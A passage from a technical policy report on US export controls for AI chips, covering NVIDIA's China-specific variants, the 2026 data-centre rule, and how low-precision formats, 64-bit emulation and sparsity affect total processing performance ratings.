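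The two limits alone would allow another round of redesigns. NVIDIA's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000 and about 8,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth, split evenly between two dies. A chip with one of those dies and half the memory would have a TPP of about 18,000 and about 4,000 GB/s of bandwidth. It would be well within both limits and a generation newer than the H200.

The other conditions make that difficult. The rule's summary restricts the new policy to chips that were already commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule. The detailed list of certifications omits this condition, but it caps a product's exports to China and Macau, measured in computing power, at half of what US customers have received of the same product. A chip made only for China has no US sales, so its cap would be zero. The applicant must also explain any change in the chip's specifications since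 launch, and an independent US laboratory must test each shipment.

The policy applies only to exports from the United States, but TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, each chip therefore goes to the United States for inspection, incurs a 25% duty there and then continues to China. Exports to Chinese companies' operations in other countries still face a presumption of denial.

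### Workaround or compliance

BIS and NVIDIA describe the redesigns differently, but they disagree less about the facts than their wording suggests. In the 2023 rule, BIS said it was adding density "to prevent technical workarounds". In the accompanying BIS press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), then Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo spoke of the need to "further shut off pathways to evade our restrictions".

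Raimondo was speaking of the whole package, which also dealt with purchases through foreign subsidiaries and with foundries that unknowingly make restricted chips. The press release lists both under "Circumvention Prevention" and puts the new thresholds that covered the A800 and H800 in a separate section, "Parameter Changes". BIS was treating the redesigned chips as the result of a fault in its own measure, and neither document accuses NVIDIA of breaking the rule.

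When NVIDIA announced the A800 in November 2022, it said that the chip met the government's test for reduced export control and that no one could program it to exceed the limit. CSET agrees on the legal point, writing that NVIDIA and other designers "legally developed" their chips below the thresholds.

In December 2023, Raimondo warned more bluntly that if a company redesigned a chip around a threshold and the chip still enabled AI, she would control it the very next day. The government did not restrict the H20, which NVIDIA had designed around the October 2023 thresholds and openly sold as compliant, until about sixteen months later.

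On this evidence, all of NVIDIA's export versions were lawful when it introduced them, but some undermined BIS's aim of limiting the training of advanced models far more than others. The H800 almost completely defeated that aim because it kept all of the H100's AI arithmetic throughput. The H20 is harder to criticize on those grounds because NVIDIA had cut the throughput needed for training by 85%, and the government restricted it over a different concern, its possible use in supercomputers. "Evasion" fits the H800 much better than the H20, though even for the H800 it describes the design's effect rather than an offence.

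### The position in late 2026

The rule of 16 November 2026 shifted the focus of control from the chip to the data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule aims to prevent companies from getting around the controls by renting computing power in third countries. The new threshold of 12 million TPP applies to a data centre's total, so replacing a few large controlled chips with many smaller ones does not avoid it. Morrison Foerster notes that splitting the chips between sites does not avoid it either if the sites are networked to share work. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that the exporter is presumed to know that a licence is necessary if a foreign data centre cannot or will not provide enough information about its customers.

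However, the new requirement still applies only to exports of chips in the existing 3A090 entry and equipment containing them, so exporters of chips outside it, such as the L20, do not need this licence. The thresholds for individual chips appear unchanged, so falling just outside 3A090 is at least as advantageous as before.

A day after BIS released the rule, NVIDIA said it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, gave no reason, and Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* reports that she did not say whether the halt was permanent. NVIDIA had sold $2.4 billion of these products to China in the quarter ended 25 October, about 2% of its revenue.

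An analyst quoted by CBS News saw the timing as a sign that NVIDIA wanted to reassure US regulators. Chinese policy may have mattered as much. Reuters reports that the United States had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, but that Beijing was withholding approval for large-scale imports and about 600,000 of the chips were in storage in Hong Kong. Several large internet companies had obtained around 10,000 each.

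The halt did not change what US law permits. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports that NVIDIA could still ship the H20 and H200 to vetted Chinese firms, but not its newer Blackwell and Rubin data-centre GPUs. Kress was speaking only of licensed Hopper products. The L20 and L2 are from a different generation, and both are below the 2023 thresholds and the bandwidth limits reported in 2025, so neither her statement nor the November rule appears to stop NVIDIA from selling them in China.

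## Checking the number formats a chip uses

Two chips with the same total processing performance can train a model at speeds that differ almost threefold if only one supports 4-bit arithmetic. The first check on a chip that meets its limit is therefore to list every number format the hardware supports and ask how narrow a format the buyer's work can tolerate.

### How a few bits hold a number

A floating-point number consists of a sign bit, exponent bits that set its size and mantissa bits that set its precision. Engineers write FP16 as E5M10 because it has five exponent bits and ten mantissa bits. BF16, the usual 16-bit format for training, is E8M7, which has more range than FP16 but less precision. FP8 comes in two versions, E4M3 and E5M2. FP4 is E2M1 and can hold only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. Integer formats space their values evenly, so INT8 holds the whole numbers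 from −128 to 127.

FP4 has too few values to represent a weight matrix on its own, so FP4 hardware uses block scaling, in which a small group of numbers shares a scale factor. If the largest number in a block is 12, dividing by a scale factor of 2 brings it down to 6, the FP4 maximum. After rounding and scaling back up, a 5.5 in the same block becomes 6 and a 0.4 becomes 0. Smaller blocks and finer scale factors reduce these rounding errors.

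MXFP4, an open industry standard, gives each block of 32 numbers an 8-bit scale factor that must be a power of two. NVIDIA's NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 and an E4M3 scale factor, which can take values between the powers of two, plus one 32-bit scale for the whole matrix. HiFloat4, which Huawei designed for its Ascend accelerators, uses 32 bits of scaling information, split across three levels, for each block of 64. Taghian, Peng and colleagues (2026), who work at Huawei, report in *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* that, with scaling information included, MXFP4 takes 4.25 bits per number and NVFP4 and HiFloat4 take 4.5. When they wrote, no Ascend chip could run HiFloat4 or MXFP4 natively.

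### Why a narrow multiplier is cheap

To multiply two floating-point numbers, a circuit adds the exponents and multiplies the mantissas. As in long multiplication, it multiplies every bit of one mantissa by every bit of the other, so the grid of cells it needs grows with the square of the mantissa's width. Including the leading 1 that floating-point formats don't store, the mantissa is 11 bits wide in FP16, 4 in E4M3 and 2 in FP4, so the grids have 121, 16 and 4 cells.

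The saving on a whole chip is much smaller than thirtyfold. The circuits that add up the products stay wide, often at 32 bits, and the wires that deliver the inputs can carry only a limited number of bits per cycle. Halving the width therefore tends to double the speed rather than quadruple it. NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports that Blackwell chips do matrix operations twice as fast in 8-bit formats as in BF16, and that FP4 is four times as fast as BF16 on the GB200 and six times as fast on the GB300.

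One circuit can also serve several formats. *Artificial Intelligence...and Artificial Performance* (McLellan, 2020) gives the example of a 16-bit unit that splits into two 8-bit units, which doubles the advertised TOPS without adding hardware. At 2 bits, the advertised TOPS could be eight times the 16-bit figure, although eight 2-bit operations cannot replace one 16-bit operation.

### What weighting by bits allows

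TPP corrects for this by weighting speed by bit length, so the same chip, rated just under 4,800, can have almost 300 TFLOPS at 16 bits, 600 at 8 bits and 1,200 at 4 bits. A buyer who can replace all 16-bit work with 4-bit work, with no loss of quality, can do four times as much work on a chip with the same rating.

Nobody has yet shown this for a whole large training run, because some layers need more precision. If a fraction *f* of the work moves to 4 bits and the rest stays at 16, the gain is:

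gain = 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f* ÷ 4)

NVIDIA recommends keeping about 15% of the network at higher precision. If that part accounts for 15% of the arithmetic, the gain is 2.8-fold. If 75% of the arithmetic is in FP4, the minimum that Taghian and colleagues claim for their recipe, the gain is 2.3-fold.

Four invented chips show how different measures handle the same choice. The last column uses the 85% case and sets chip W at 1.

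| Chip | 16-bit TFLOPS | 4-bit TFLOPS | TPP | Training speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 300 | none | 4,800 | 1.0 |
| X | 300 | 1,200 | 4,800 | 2.8 |
| Y | 200 | 1,200 | 4,800 | 2.3 |
| Z | 300 | 2,400 | 9,600 | 3.9 |

TPP's weakness is that it cannot distinguish W from X, but a limit on 16-bit speed alone would be worse. Such a limit would not distinguish Z from W either, and a designer could keep adding 4-bit units without raising the chip's rating. A limit on raw operations per second, whatever their width, would instead be too lenient on 16-bit arithmetic. If set at 1,200 trillion, it would allow a chip with 1,199 TFLOPS of purely 16-bit arithmetic, which is a fifth faster than an H100 at 16 bits and has a TPP of nearly 19,200.

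Chip Y's 4-bit units run at six times its 16-bit speed, as on the GB300. FP4 this fast raises the chip's TPP, so its designer has to slow the whole chip down to stay under the threshold.

The comparison with 16 bits also overstates the gain from FP4, since many developers already train in FP8. Moving 85% of the work from 16 bits to 8 gives a 1.7-fold speedup, and moving that work from 8 bits to 4 gives only a further 1.6-fold speedup. Both figures are upper limits because they assume peak speeds and leave out the time spent converting numbers between formats and doing everything in a training run besides matrix multiplication.

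The number formats that the export versions support depend on their generation. The H20's TPP of 2,368 corresponds to 148 TFLOPS at 16 bits and 296 at 8, and the chip has no 4-bit floating-point (FP4) units. The RTX Pro 6000D belongs to Blackwell, NVIDIA's first generation with native FP4. At a similar TPP, it could offer nearly 600 TFLOPS at 4 bits, unless NVIDIA has capped that format separately.

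### Whether models still train well

DeepSeek provided the best-known evidence that 8-bit training works when it trained V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, on 14.8 trillion tokens with most of the matrix multiplication in FP8. According to its technical report of December 2024, each block of 128 by 128 weights shared a scale factor, as did each run of 128 activations, the intermediate values that pass between layers. The H800's matrix units kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding FP8 products, so DeepSeek's software moved the partial sums to the ordinary cores every 128 steps and added them there at 32 bits. Attention, the output layer and a few other sensitive parts stayed at 16 or 32 bits.

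DeepSeek compared FP8 with BF16 on two models smaller than V3, but did not train a 16-bit version of V3 itself. The two models had about 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, and each was trained on roughly a trillion tokens. The training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, differed by less than 0.25% between the formats. For large language models, then, the 8-bit column of a chip's specification sheet is close to the right one for measuring its compute.

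At 4 bits the evidence is newer and the gap is larger. In 2025 NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4 and an identical one in FP8. It kept 16% of the linear layers in BF16 and used three techniques to limit rounding damage:

- **Hadamard transforms** mix neighbouring values before rounding, so that one very large number does not force the rest of its block to zero.
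- **Stochastic rounding** rounds gradients, the signals that tell the model how to change its weights, up or down at random. A value of 2.2 becomes 2 four times out of five and 3 otherwise, which is right on average.
- **Two-dimensional scaling** gives each 16-by-16 block of weights one scale factor, so that the weights round the same way in the forward and backward passes.

The 4-bit NVFP4 model's loss stayed within 1% of the FP8 model's for most of the run and ended slightly more than 1.5% higher. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the NVFP4 model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model 62.62%. On coding tests the NVFP4 model averaged 56.7% against 59.5%, a gap that NVIDIA suspects is partly noise.

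Several groups have since tried to narrow the gap. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) combines the best features of earlier recipes. *Full-Stack FP4* (2026) extends 4-bit numbers to attention and to the optimizer, the part of the training software that updates the weights. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes the largest training run.

| Work | Parameters | Tokens | Compared with | Loss gap |
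|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | Full FP8 run | just over 1.5% |
| Agrusa and colleagues, dense model | 8 billion | 1 trillion | Full BF16 run | under 1.2% |
| Agrusa and colleagues, mixture of experts | 30 billion | 1 trillion | Full BF16 run | under 0.81% |
| *Full-Stack FP4* | 3 billion | 64 billion | Full BF16 run | 0.84% |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion | 20 trillion | Short BF16 branches | under 0.4% |

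A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token; Nemotron 3 Ultra uses 55 billion of its 550 billion.

The best-looking figure, Ultra's, comes from the weakest comparison. NVIDIA took copies of the model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, switched each to BF16 and trained it for another 74 billion tokens. This measures how much a 4-bit model recovers when its precision improves, and a model trained in BF16 from the start might have done better still. At 16 trillion tokens the gap shrank almost to zero, but training was going wrong for both versions at that point, so the result is weak evidence about FP4.

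Ultra's training broke down twice. NVIDIA traced the first failure, at about 8 trillion tokens, to summing some gradients in BF16 instead of 32-bit numbers. It never found the cause of the second, but FP4 was probably not the cause, or at least not the only one, because switching every tensor to BF16 did not fix the problem. The first failure is more useful to an assessor because it shows that training still needs higher precision for sums. TPP does not depend on the precision of the sums, so a designer can provide 32-bit sums without raising the chip's rating.

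*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a smaller model in the same family, with 120 billion parameters, which NVIDIA trained on 25 trillion tokens in NVFP4. As a test, NVIDIA switched a copy to an 8-bit format at 19 trillion tokens. The copy's loss improved, but it made no lasting gain on any of the benchmarks.

### What the remaining gap costs

One NVIDIA experiment gives a rough conversion from loss to computing. On an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens, the final loss was about 2.5% higher with MXFP4 than with BF16, and about 1.5% higher with NVFP4. Closing that gap of about one percentage point took MXFP4 36% more training tokens, and so about 36% more computing.

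If closing the rest of the gap took extra training at the same rate, closing 1.5% would take nearly 60% more training and cut the 2.8-fold gain to 1.7, no better than FP8. Closing 0.4% would leave a gain of about 2.4. The rate surely varies between models and probably rises in longer runs, so these figures are only a guide. Benchmark scores barely moved in most comparisons, so a buyer who cares about those might keep nearly all of the 2.8-fold gain. A reasonable allowance for training on a chip with good FP4 support is therefore between 1.7 and 2.8 times its 16-bit speed, and FP8 already provides most of that.

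The results also include clear failures, nearly all from attempts to put every layer in FP4. When NVIDIA tried this, training diverged, meaning the loss shot up and did not recover. Agrusa and colleagues found the same with their improved recipe, but on the 8-billion-parameter model the divergence began only after 300 billion tokens. They also found that the ranking of recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker ones often led at first. This is a reason for caution about *Full-Stack FP4*, whose run stopped at 64 billion tokens.

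*UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter training run with an alternative scale factor finished 1.1% behind BF16. A comparison run in ordinary NVFP4 with all eligible layers at 4 bits had repeated loss spikes and finished well behind, though the two recipes differed in more than the scale factor.

Damage from low precision can also build up unnoticed. In a test on a 30-billion-parameter model, NVFP4 produced about three times as many gradients of exactly zero as BF16, because it rounded small values to zero. A weight with a zero gradient gets no training signal from that step. By the end of Nemotron 3 Super's training, 7% of its parameters had zero gradients.

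It matters more to a regulator whether the gap between FP4 and BF16 training grows with scale than how large it is today. *Rethinking Shrinkage Bias in LLM FP4 Pretraining* (2026) fits a trend to models of 10 million to 324 million parameters and finds that the gap shrinks as training compute rises. Its longer runs, on models of up to 124 billion parameters, still show a gap.

Chinese developers may not need NVIDIA's format to benefit from 4-bit training. Taghian and colleagues trained models of up to 30 billion parameters with HiFloat4 and came within about 1% of full precision using only one stabilising technique. They simulated the 4-bit arithmetic on hardware that computed in BF16. The accuracy results should carry over to a chip with native support, but they don't show how fast that chip would be.

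Running a finished model requires less numerical precision than training one. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares a released model in BF16 and in the 4-bit NVFP4 format. Both versions scored 52.2% on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software. The 4-bit version lost about 1 point on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and 2.4 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of long command-line tasks. It gained 1.9 points on GDPval, a test of professional work. For inference, an assessor can normally use a chip's stated 4-bit speed without discounting it.

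### Where the definition of bit length is uncertain

**Mixed inputs.** Some software stores weights at 4 bits and activations at 8 or 16. NVIDIA, for example, ran OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B with MXFP4 weights and MXFP8 activations. A multiplier that takes a 4-bit weight and a 16-bit activation is much smaller than a full 16-bit multiplier, but its operations still count as 16-bit in the rating because the wider input sets the bit length. Many chips expand the weights to 16 bits before multiplying, so the 4-bit format saves memory but the arithmetic is 16-bit. The error to look for is calculating TPP from the narrower input, which would understate it by a factor of two or four.

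**Shared scale factors.** Including the scale factors would bring NVFP4 to 4.5 bits per number instead of 4, and raise the TPP of 1,200 TFLOPS from 4,800 to 5,400. The lower figure fits the rule's wording better because the hardware multiplies the 4-bit elements first and then applies the scale factors to each block's partial sum, so the inputs to the main multiplication have 4 bits. For today's formats the difference is 6% to 13%, which matters only near a threshold. But a designer could widen it by shrinking the blocks. With an 8-bit scale factor for every two numbers, each number would take up 8 bits of storage and still count as 4. Calculating the stored bits per number for any unfamiliar format would expose this, and a figure far above the nominal width would be worth questioning.

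**Arithmetic without multiplication.** Microsoft researchers have trained language models, called BitNet b1.58, in which every weight is −1, 0 or +1. Multiplying by such a weight means adding the activation, subtracting it or skipping it, so a chip built for these models needs no multipliers. The researchers reported in 2024 that the models matched 16-bit models of the same size from about 3 billion parameters up, a small size by current standards.

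A chip can also replace multiplication with table lookups. If weights can only be −1 or +1, four activations have 16 possible signed sums. The chip can calculate all 16 once and then look up the right one for each row of weights, so one lookup replaces four multiply-accumulates.

The sensible way to calculate TPP for either chip is to count the pairs of weights and activations it combines per second and use the bit width of the activations. A chip that combines 500 trillion pairs per second with 8-bit activations would have a TPP of 2 × 500 × 8, or 8,000. A vendor might argue that either chip performs no multiplications and so has a TPP of zero. That reading seems wrong, because the rule defines the operation by its formula, D = A × B + C, and adding or subtracting A gives the same result as multiplying it by 1 or −1. The rule's text is unclear on this, so an exporter should ask BIS before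 relying on either answer.

A format missing from the data sheet does not always change a chip's rating. Suppose a data sheet lists only 250 TFLOPS at 16 bits, a TPP of 4,000. If the chip also runs FP4 at four times that speed, its TPP is still 4,000, so the omission hides useful capability but not a breach. If FP4 runs at six times the speed, the true TPP is 6,000 and the chip is over the limit. Formats left out of the marketing often appear in instruction manuals, compilers and software libraries. A timed matrix multiplication in each format is better evidence, provided the tester knows how to call that format.

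### Building 64-bit arithmetic from 8-bit parts

Narrow formats can also undermine older controls on supercomputers, which counted 64-bit arithmetic, the kind used in scientific simulation. NVIDIA has given 64-bit arithmetic a low priority. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 64-bit performance doubled every 2.05 to 3.79 years, far more slowly than 16-bit performance. A measure that counts only 64-bit work therefore misses a growing share of what a GPU can do, and software can now use some of that uncounted capacity to produce 64-bit results.

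The method is called the Ozaki scheme, after Katsuhisa Ozaki. A 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant bits, so the software splits each matrix into about eight slices of roughly 7 bits that add up to the original. It multiplies pairs of slices with the chip's INT8 units, which give exact results, and then adds the products together with the right scaling. Eight slices per matrix make 64 pairs, and about 36 of them are large enough to affect the answer.

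A newer version needs fewer multiplications. It divides the matrix entries by each of about 15 small whole numbers, keeps only the remainders, and does one INT8 matrix multiplication per divisor. It then uses the Chinese remainder theorem to recover the full product from the results.

Ozaki, Uchino and Imamura tested this version in 2025. On an RTX 4090 gaming card, whose native 64-bit units peak at about 1.3 TFLOPS, they measured 7.4 to 9.8 TFLOPS of emulated 64-bit matrix multiplication. On a GH200, whose H100-generation GPU has strong native 64-bit units, they measured 56.6 to 80.2 TFLOPS, and the upper end was faster than those units.

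Emulating 64-bit arithmetic with 8-bit operations should raise the H800's 64-bit speed from only about 1 TFLOPS to tens of TFLOPS, because the chip has the H100's full 8-bit speed. The H20's native 64-bit speed is also about 1 TFLOPS, but it has only about 15% of the H100's 8-bit speed, which suggests roughly 8 to 12 TFLOPS with emulation.

Emulation helps only with dense matrix multiplication, and it needs extra memory for the slices or remainders. It would do little for many simulations, including much of weather and fluid modelling, which spend their time on other operations or waiting for data. Emulation does not evade a TPP limit, because TPP already counts the INT8 operations that emulation uses. A designer also could not evade the limit by building 16-bit arithmetic from 8-bit units. Each 16-bit integer multiplication takes four 8-bit ones, but the 8-bit units allowed under the same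 TPP are only twice as fast, so the chip would have half the 16-bit speed that the limit already permits.

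## Checking sparsity claims

After listing a chip's number formats, an assessor has to find out whether the stated speeds are dense or sparse, and how much of the extra speed from sparsity a buyer could use in practice.

### How a chip skips zeros

NVIDIA's GPUs since the Ampere generation of 2020 can skip zeros that fall in a regular pattern, called structured sparsity. In this 2:4 pattern, at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. AMD and Meta have adopted it for their own chips, according to *SpenseGPT* (2026), a paper on removing weights from language models.

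If a chip multiplies the weights 0.9, −0.1, 0.2 and −0.7 by the activations 2, 3, 1 and 4 and adds the results, it gets 1.8 − 0.3 + 0.2 − 2.8 = −1.1. Pruning sets the two weights smallest in magnitude, −0.1 and 0.2, to zero. The chip then stores only 0.9 and −0.7, each with a 2-bit number for its position. It uses the positions to select the matching activations, 2 and 4, and calculates 1.8 − 2.8 = −1.0. This takes two multiplications instead of four, but the result is off by 0.1.

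The same multipliers can therefore process a matrix up to twice as fast. The vendor doubles the figure on the data sheet by counting the skipped multiplications as if the chip had done them. Memory use falls by less than half because the positions of the remaining weights also take up space, so four 8-bit weights shrink from 32 bits to 20.

### Which figure a brochure gives

NVIDIA advertises the RTX 5090D gaming card at 2,375 "AI TOPS", a 4-bit figure with sparsity. An assessor who treated it as dense would calculate a TPP of 9,500, almost twice the 4,800 limit for gaming cards. The dense speed is half as high, so the correct TPP is 4,750 and the card is exempt.

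NVIDIA normally uses sparse figures in its headlines, according to *Jensen Math Changes Every Year*, an article by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. The sparsity label is usually in a footnote, and it can change. NVIDIA's specification table for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, lists 50 PFLOPS (50,000 TFLOPS) for FP4 inference and 35 PFLOPS for FP4 training. Footnotes mark the first figure as sparse and the second as dense. In an earlier post, NVIDIA had labeled the 50 PFLOPS figure only as "Transformer Engine compute", and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported it at the launch with no label.

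Halving a sparse figure doesn't always give the dense one. Halving Rubin's would give 25 PFLOPS and a TPP of 100,000, but its dense speed is 35 PFLOPS, which gives a TPP of 140,000. For Rubin CPX, a related chip for processing long prompts, the sparse figure is 1.5 times the dense one. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils Rubin CPX Amidst Chart-Topping Blackwell Ultra MLPerf Results* repeats NVIDIA's headline figure of 30 PFLOPS, and SemiAnalysis' *Another Giant Leap* puts the dense speed at 20 PFLOPS.

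Comparing a chip's speeds across formats sometimes reveals an unlabelled sparse figure. Rubin's dense speed doubles from 17.5 PFLOPS at 8 bits to 35 at 4 bits, so a 4-bit figure of 50 PFLOPS stands out. If every speed on a data sheet is sparse, the ratios look normal and this check fails. The assessor then has to calculate the dense speed from the hardware, as for the H100.

### Hardware that skips far more than half

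Because TPP counts only dense work, a designer can keep the number of multipliers low and use the chip's area for skipping zeros. Joshi's *Moffett Chip Targets AI Sparsity* describes three accelerator cards for which Moffett AI, a start-up based in Shenzhen, claims a 32-fold gain from sparsity. Nothing suggests that Moffett designed its chip with export limits in mind.

*Moffett Antoum* (Xiao, 2023) describes the chip behind those cards. The hardware divides the weights into banks of 16, 32 or 64 and keeps the same number of weights in each bank. At the highest sparsity setting, it keeps 2 weights out of 64 and stores a 6-bit position with each.

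The chip has 18,432 multipliers running at 800 MHz, which gives 29.5 dense TOPS at 8 bits, as Xiao states. For 16-bit work, the slides list both 14.7 and 18.4 TFLOPS. The higher figure includes 3.7 TFLOPS from a separate vector unit, so it is safer to use in a formula that adds up all processing units. That figure gives a TPP of about 294 and, on a 340 mm² die, a density below 0.9, both far below the 3A090 thresholds. If the full 32-fold gain from sparsity counted, the 8-bit speed would be 944 TOPS and the TPP about 7,600.

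The benchmarks support much of the claim for image recognition. On ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the one-chip card processed 31,679 images per second in MLPerf, an industry benchmark. An image normally takes about 8.2 billion operations, so the card did the equivalent of 260 dense TOPS, almost nine times its dense rating. In an image-sharpening demonstration, compressing the model eightfold raised the speed from 9 to 59 frames per second, a 6.6-fold gain.

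These MLPerf scores are not comparable with most others. ServeTheHome's *Moffett Antoum AI Inference Accelerator at Hot Chips 2023* (2023) explains that the closed division, where everyone runs the same model, doesn't allow Moffett's sparsity, so the company entered the open division. Xiao lists the speeds but not the accuracy of the pruned models.

The evidence for language models is weaker. Xiao reports that eight of the largest cards, with 24 chips in total, ran the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM at 16.2 milliseconds per token with 32-fold sparsity. Reading all the weights at one byte each would have taken at least 87 milliseconds, so pruning evidently saved a lot of memory traffic. But Xiao doesn't report BLOOM's accuracy with 31 of every 32 weights removed, and there is good reason to doubt that the pruned model would still be useful.

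A more ambitious version of this design could have a TPP just under 2,400, which is almost 300 dense TOPS at 8 bits. With the ninefold gain from ResNet-50, it would do the equivalent of about 2,700 TOPS, more than an H100's dense 1,979. Its official rating would greatly understate its performance for a buyer who wants to run image recognition on surveillance video. An assessor should therefore ask what sparsity the hardware supports and which of the buyer's models tolerate it.

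### Ratings that set allowances between states

Under a treaty that limits each state's computing power, each state wants its own chips rated low and its rival's chips rated high.

Suppose two states may each hold 160 million TPP, and both use chips with a dense TPP of 16,000 and a sparse TPP of 32,000. If the first state's chips are counted at the dense rating and its rival's at the sparse rating, the first state may have 10,000 chips and the rival only 5,000. The first state's negotiators could defend both ratings with true statements, arguing that their own developers never use the sparse mode and that the rival's vendor advertises the higher speed.

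Using one convention for everybody removes this trick. Dense figures are the better choice because they don't depend on how much pruning a model tolerates. Del Sozzo and colleagues base their main trends in GPU performance on dense operations and show the effect of sparsity separately. But a dense convention still favours a state whose chips resemble Moffett's, so a treaty would need a separate provision for hardware that skips much more than half the work.

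### Sparse-only chips and adaptive compression

The US rule uses the dense value to rate a chip that supports both sparse and dense matrices. Moffett's chip supports both, so its low rating is correct. The wording doesn't make clear how to rate a chip that accepts only sparse matrices.

A data-centre chip with a 700 mm² die might have a sparse-only speed of 500 TOPS at 8 bits. Its multipliers perform 250 of those TOPS, and the rest are skipped operations. Counting the skipped operations gives the chip a TPP of 4,000 and a density of 5.7, which puts it in 3A090.b. Without them, the figures are 2,000 and 2.9, and the chip is outside 3A090.

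The lower rating seems more sensible, because software can make such a chip do dense work. It splits each group of weights (a, b, c, d) into (a, b, 0, 0) and (0, 0, c, d), runs both through the chip and adds the results. This takes two passes, so the dense speed is 250 TOPS. The argument for the higher rating is that the rule uses the highest speed the manufacturer claims, and this vendor might list only 500 TOPS in its brochure. An exporter with a chip like this should calculate both ratings and ask BIS before relying on the lower one.

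A chip that skips zeros wherever they occur is harder to rate because its speed depends on the data. It would process a matrix of all zeros in almost no time, so its theoretical maximum isn't a useful figure. The only stable figure is its rate on data without zeros, which is the dense rate.

Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, explain that NVIDIA's Rubin applies the 2:4 pattern to activations while the model is running, whereas earlier chips applied it to weights in advance. In attention, the part of a model that compares tokens with each other, the chip calculates the scores densely, keeps two of every four, and uses only those in the following steps. This appears simpler than NVIDIA's description, which credited the 50 PFLOPS to "hardware-accelerated adaptive compression" and so suggested a gain that varies with the data.

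In this mode, the chip drops half of the values regardless of what they are, so its speed is fixed and only the loss of accuracy depends on the data. Rubin therefore fits the existing wording, with a dense TPP of 140,000. Counting its sparse mode would raise that to 200,000, but the difference does not matter for a chip so far above every limit. For a chip designed to fall just under a limit, the sparse mode could add up to 43% more performance that the dense figure would not count.

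### How much of the gain survives

Qin (2026), in *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?*, tested 2:4 sparsity in language models on three NVIDIA GPUs. Adding sparse weights to FP8 made the linear layers, which do most of a model's matrix multiplication, run 1.65 times as fast on an L40S, 1.42 times on an H100 and 1.33 times on an RTX Pro 6000. The gain for a complete model was smaller. The table gives Qin's results for Llama-3.1-8B on one H100, showing speed in tokens per second and scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

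| Version | Reading prompts | Writing, one user | Writing, 64 users | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit | 41,400 | 136 | 6,424 | 59.6% |
| 2:4 16-bit | 40,700 | 115 | 6,477 | 62.4% |
| Dense FP8 | 58,900 | 198 | 8,556 | 56.8% |
| 2:4 FP8 | 74,600 | 234 | 9,914 | 61.2% |

Sparsity gave no speedup at 16 bits, but at 8 bits it sped up reading by 27% and writing by 16% to 18%. None of the differences in GSM8K score is statistically significant. The speedup also depends on batch size. *SpenseGPT* reports nearly twofold speedups for large inputs on a B200, but the sparse mode was sometimes slower than the dense one for small inputs. *SparseForge* (2026) reports more favourable results, with gains for a complete 7-billion-parameter model on an H800.

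The accuracy in the table comes from a model that its developers retrained on 13 billion tokens after pruning. Without retraining, the FP8 version's GSM8K score fell from 55.2% to 2.8%. A pruned model that Qin retrained on 1 billion tokens predicted text about as well as the 13-billion-token model but solved only 31% of the problems. If a vendor shows only that a pruned model still predicts text well, that is weak evidence that it still reasons well.

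Sparse FP4 on Blackwell did worse. After the same 1 billion tokens of retraining, the model scored 13%, compared with 46% for dense FP4. Sparse FP4 requires zeros in adjacent pairs, a stricter pattern that discards more of the useful weights.

Using fewer bits is usually a better way to gain speed than pruning weights. On the H100, 2:4 weights at 16 bits ran at 74% of the speed of dense FP8, and across the tests their error was five to sixteen times as large. According to Qin, the error is larger because extra precision in the remaining weights cannot restore what pruning removed. For weights that follow a bell curve, dropping the two smallest of every four causes an error of 36%, however many bits the others have. Dense 5-bit integers use as much space as 2:4 weights at 8 bits but have an error of 5.5%.

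Sparsity therefore helps most on a chip with no narrower format available, such as the H20, whose lowest floating-point format is FP8. If NVIDIA left the H20's sparse mode enabled and the chip gained the same factor of 1.42 as the H100, its 8-bit speed on linear layers would rise from 296 to about 420 TFLOPS, equivalent to a TPP of almost 3,400 instead of 2,368. A buyer would have to retrain every model to get this speedup, and few seem to have done so. Qin notes that vLLM and LLM Compressor, two widely used open-source programs for running and compressing models, dropped 2:4 support in 2026 for lack of users.

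Rubin could change this because it prunes activations instead of weights. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports NVIDIA's claim that most models need no retraining, along with slides showing sparse scores close to dense ones. NVIDIA ran these tests itself. Qin's results for pruned activations are less encouraging. With 2:4 sparse inputs to the linear layers at 8 bits, Qwen3-8B scored 26 points lower on GSM8K than with a dense 4-bit format. Pruning attention scores did less harm and sometimes helped the model find facts in long documents. Testing a buyer's own model with the mode on and off would give better evidence than either source.

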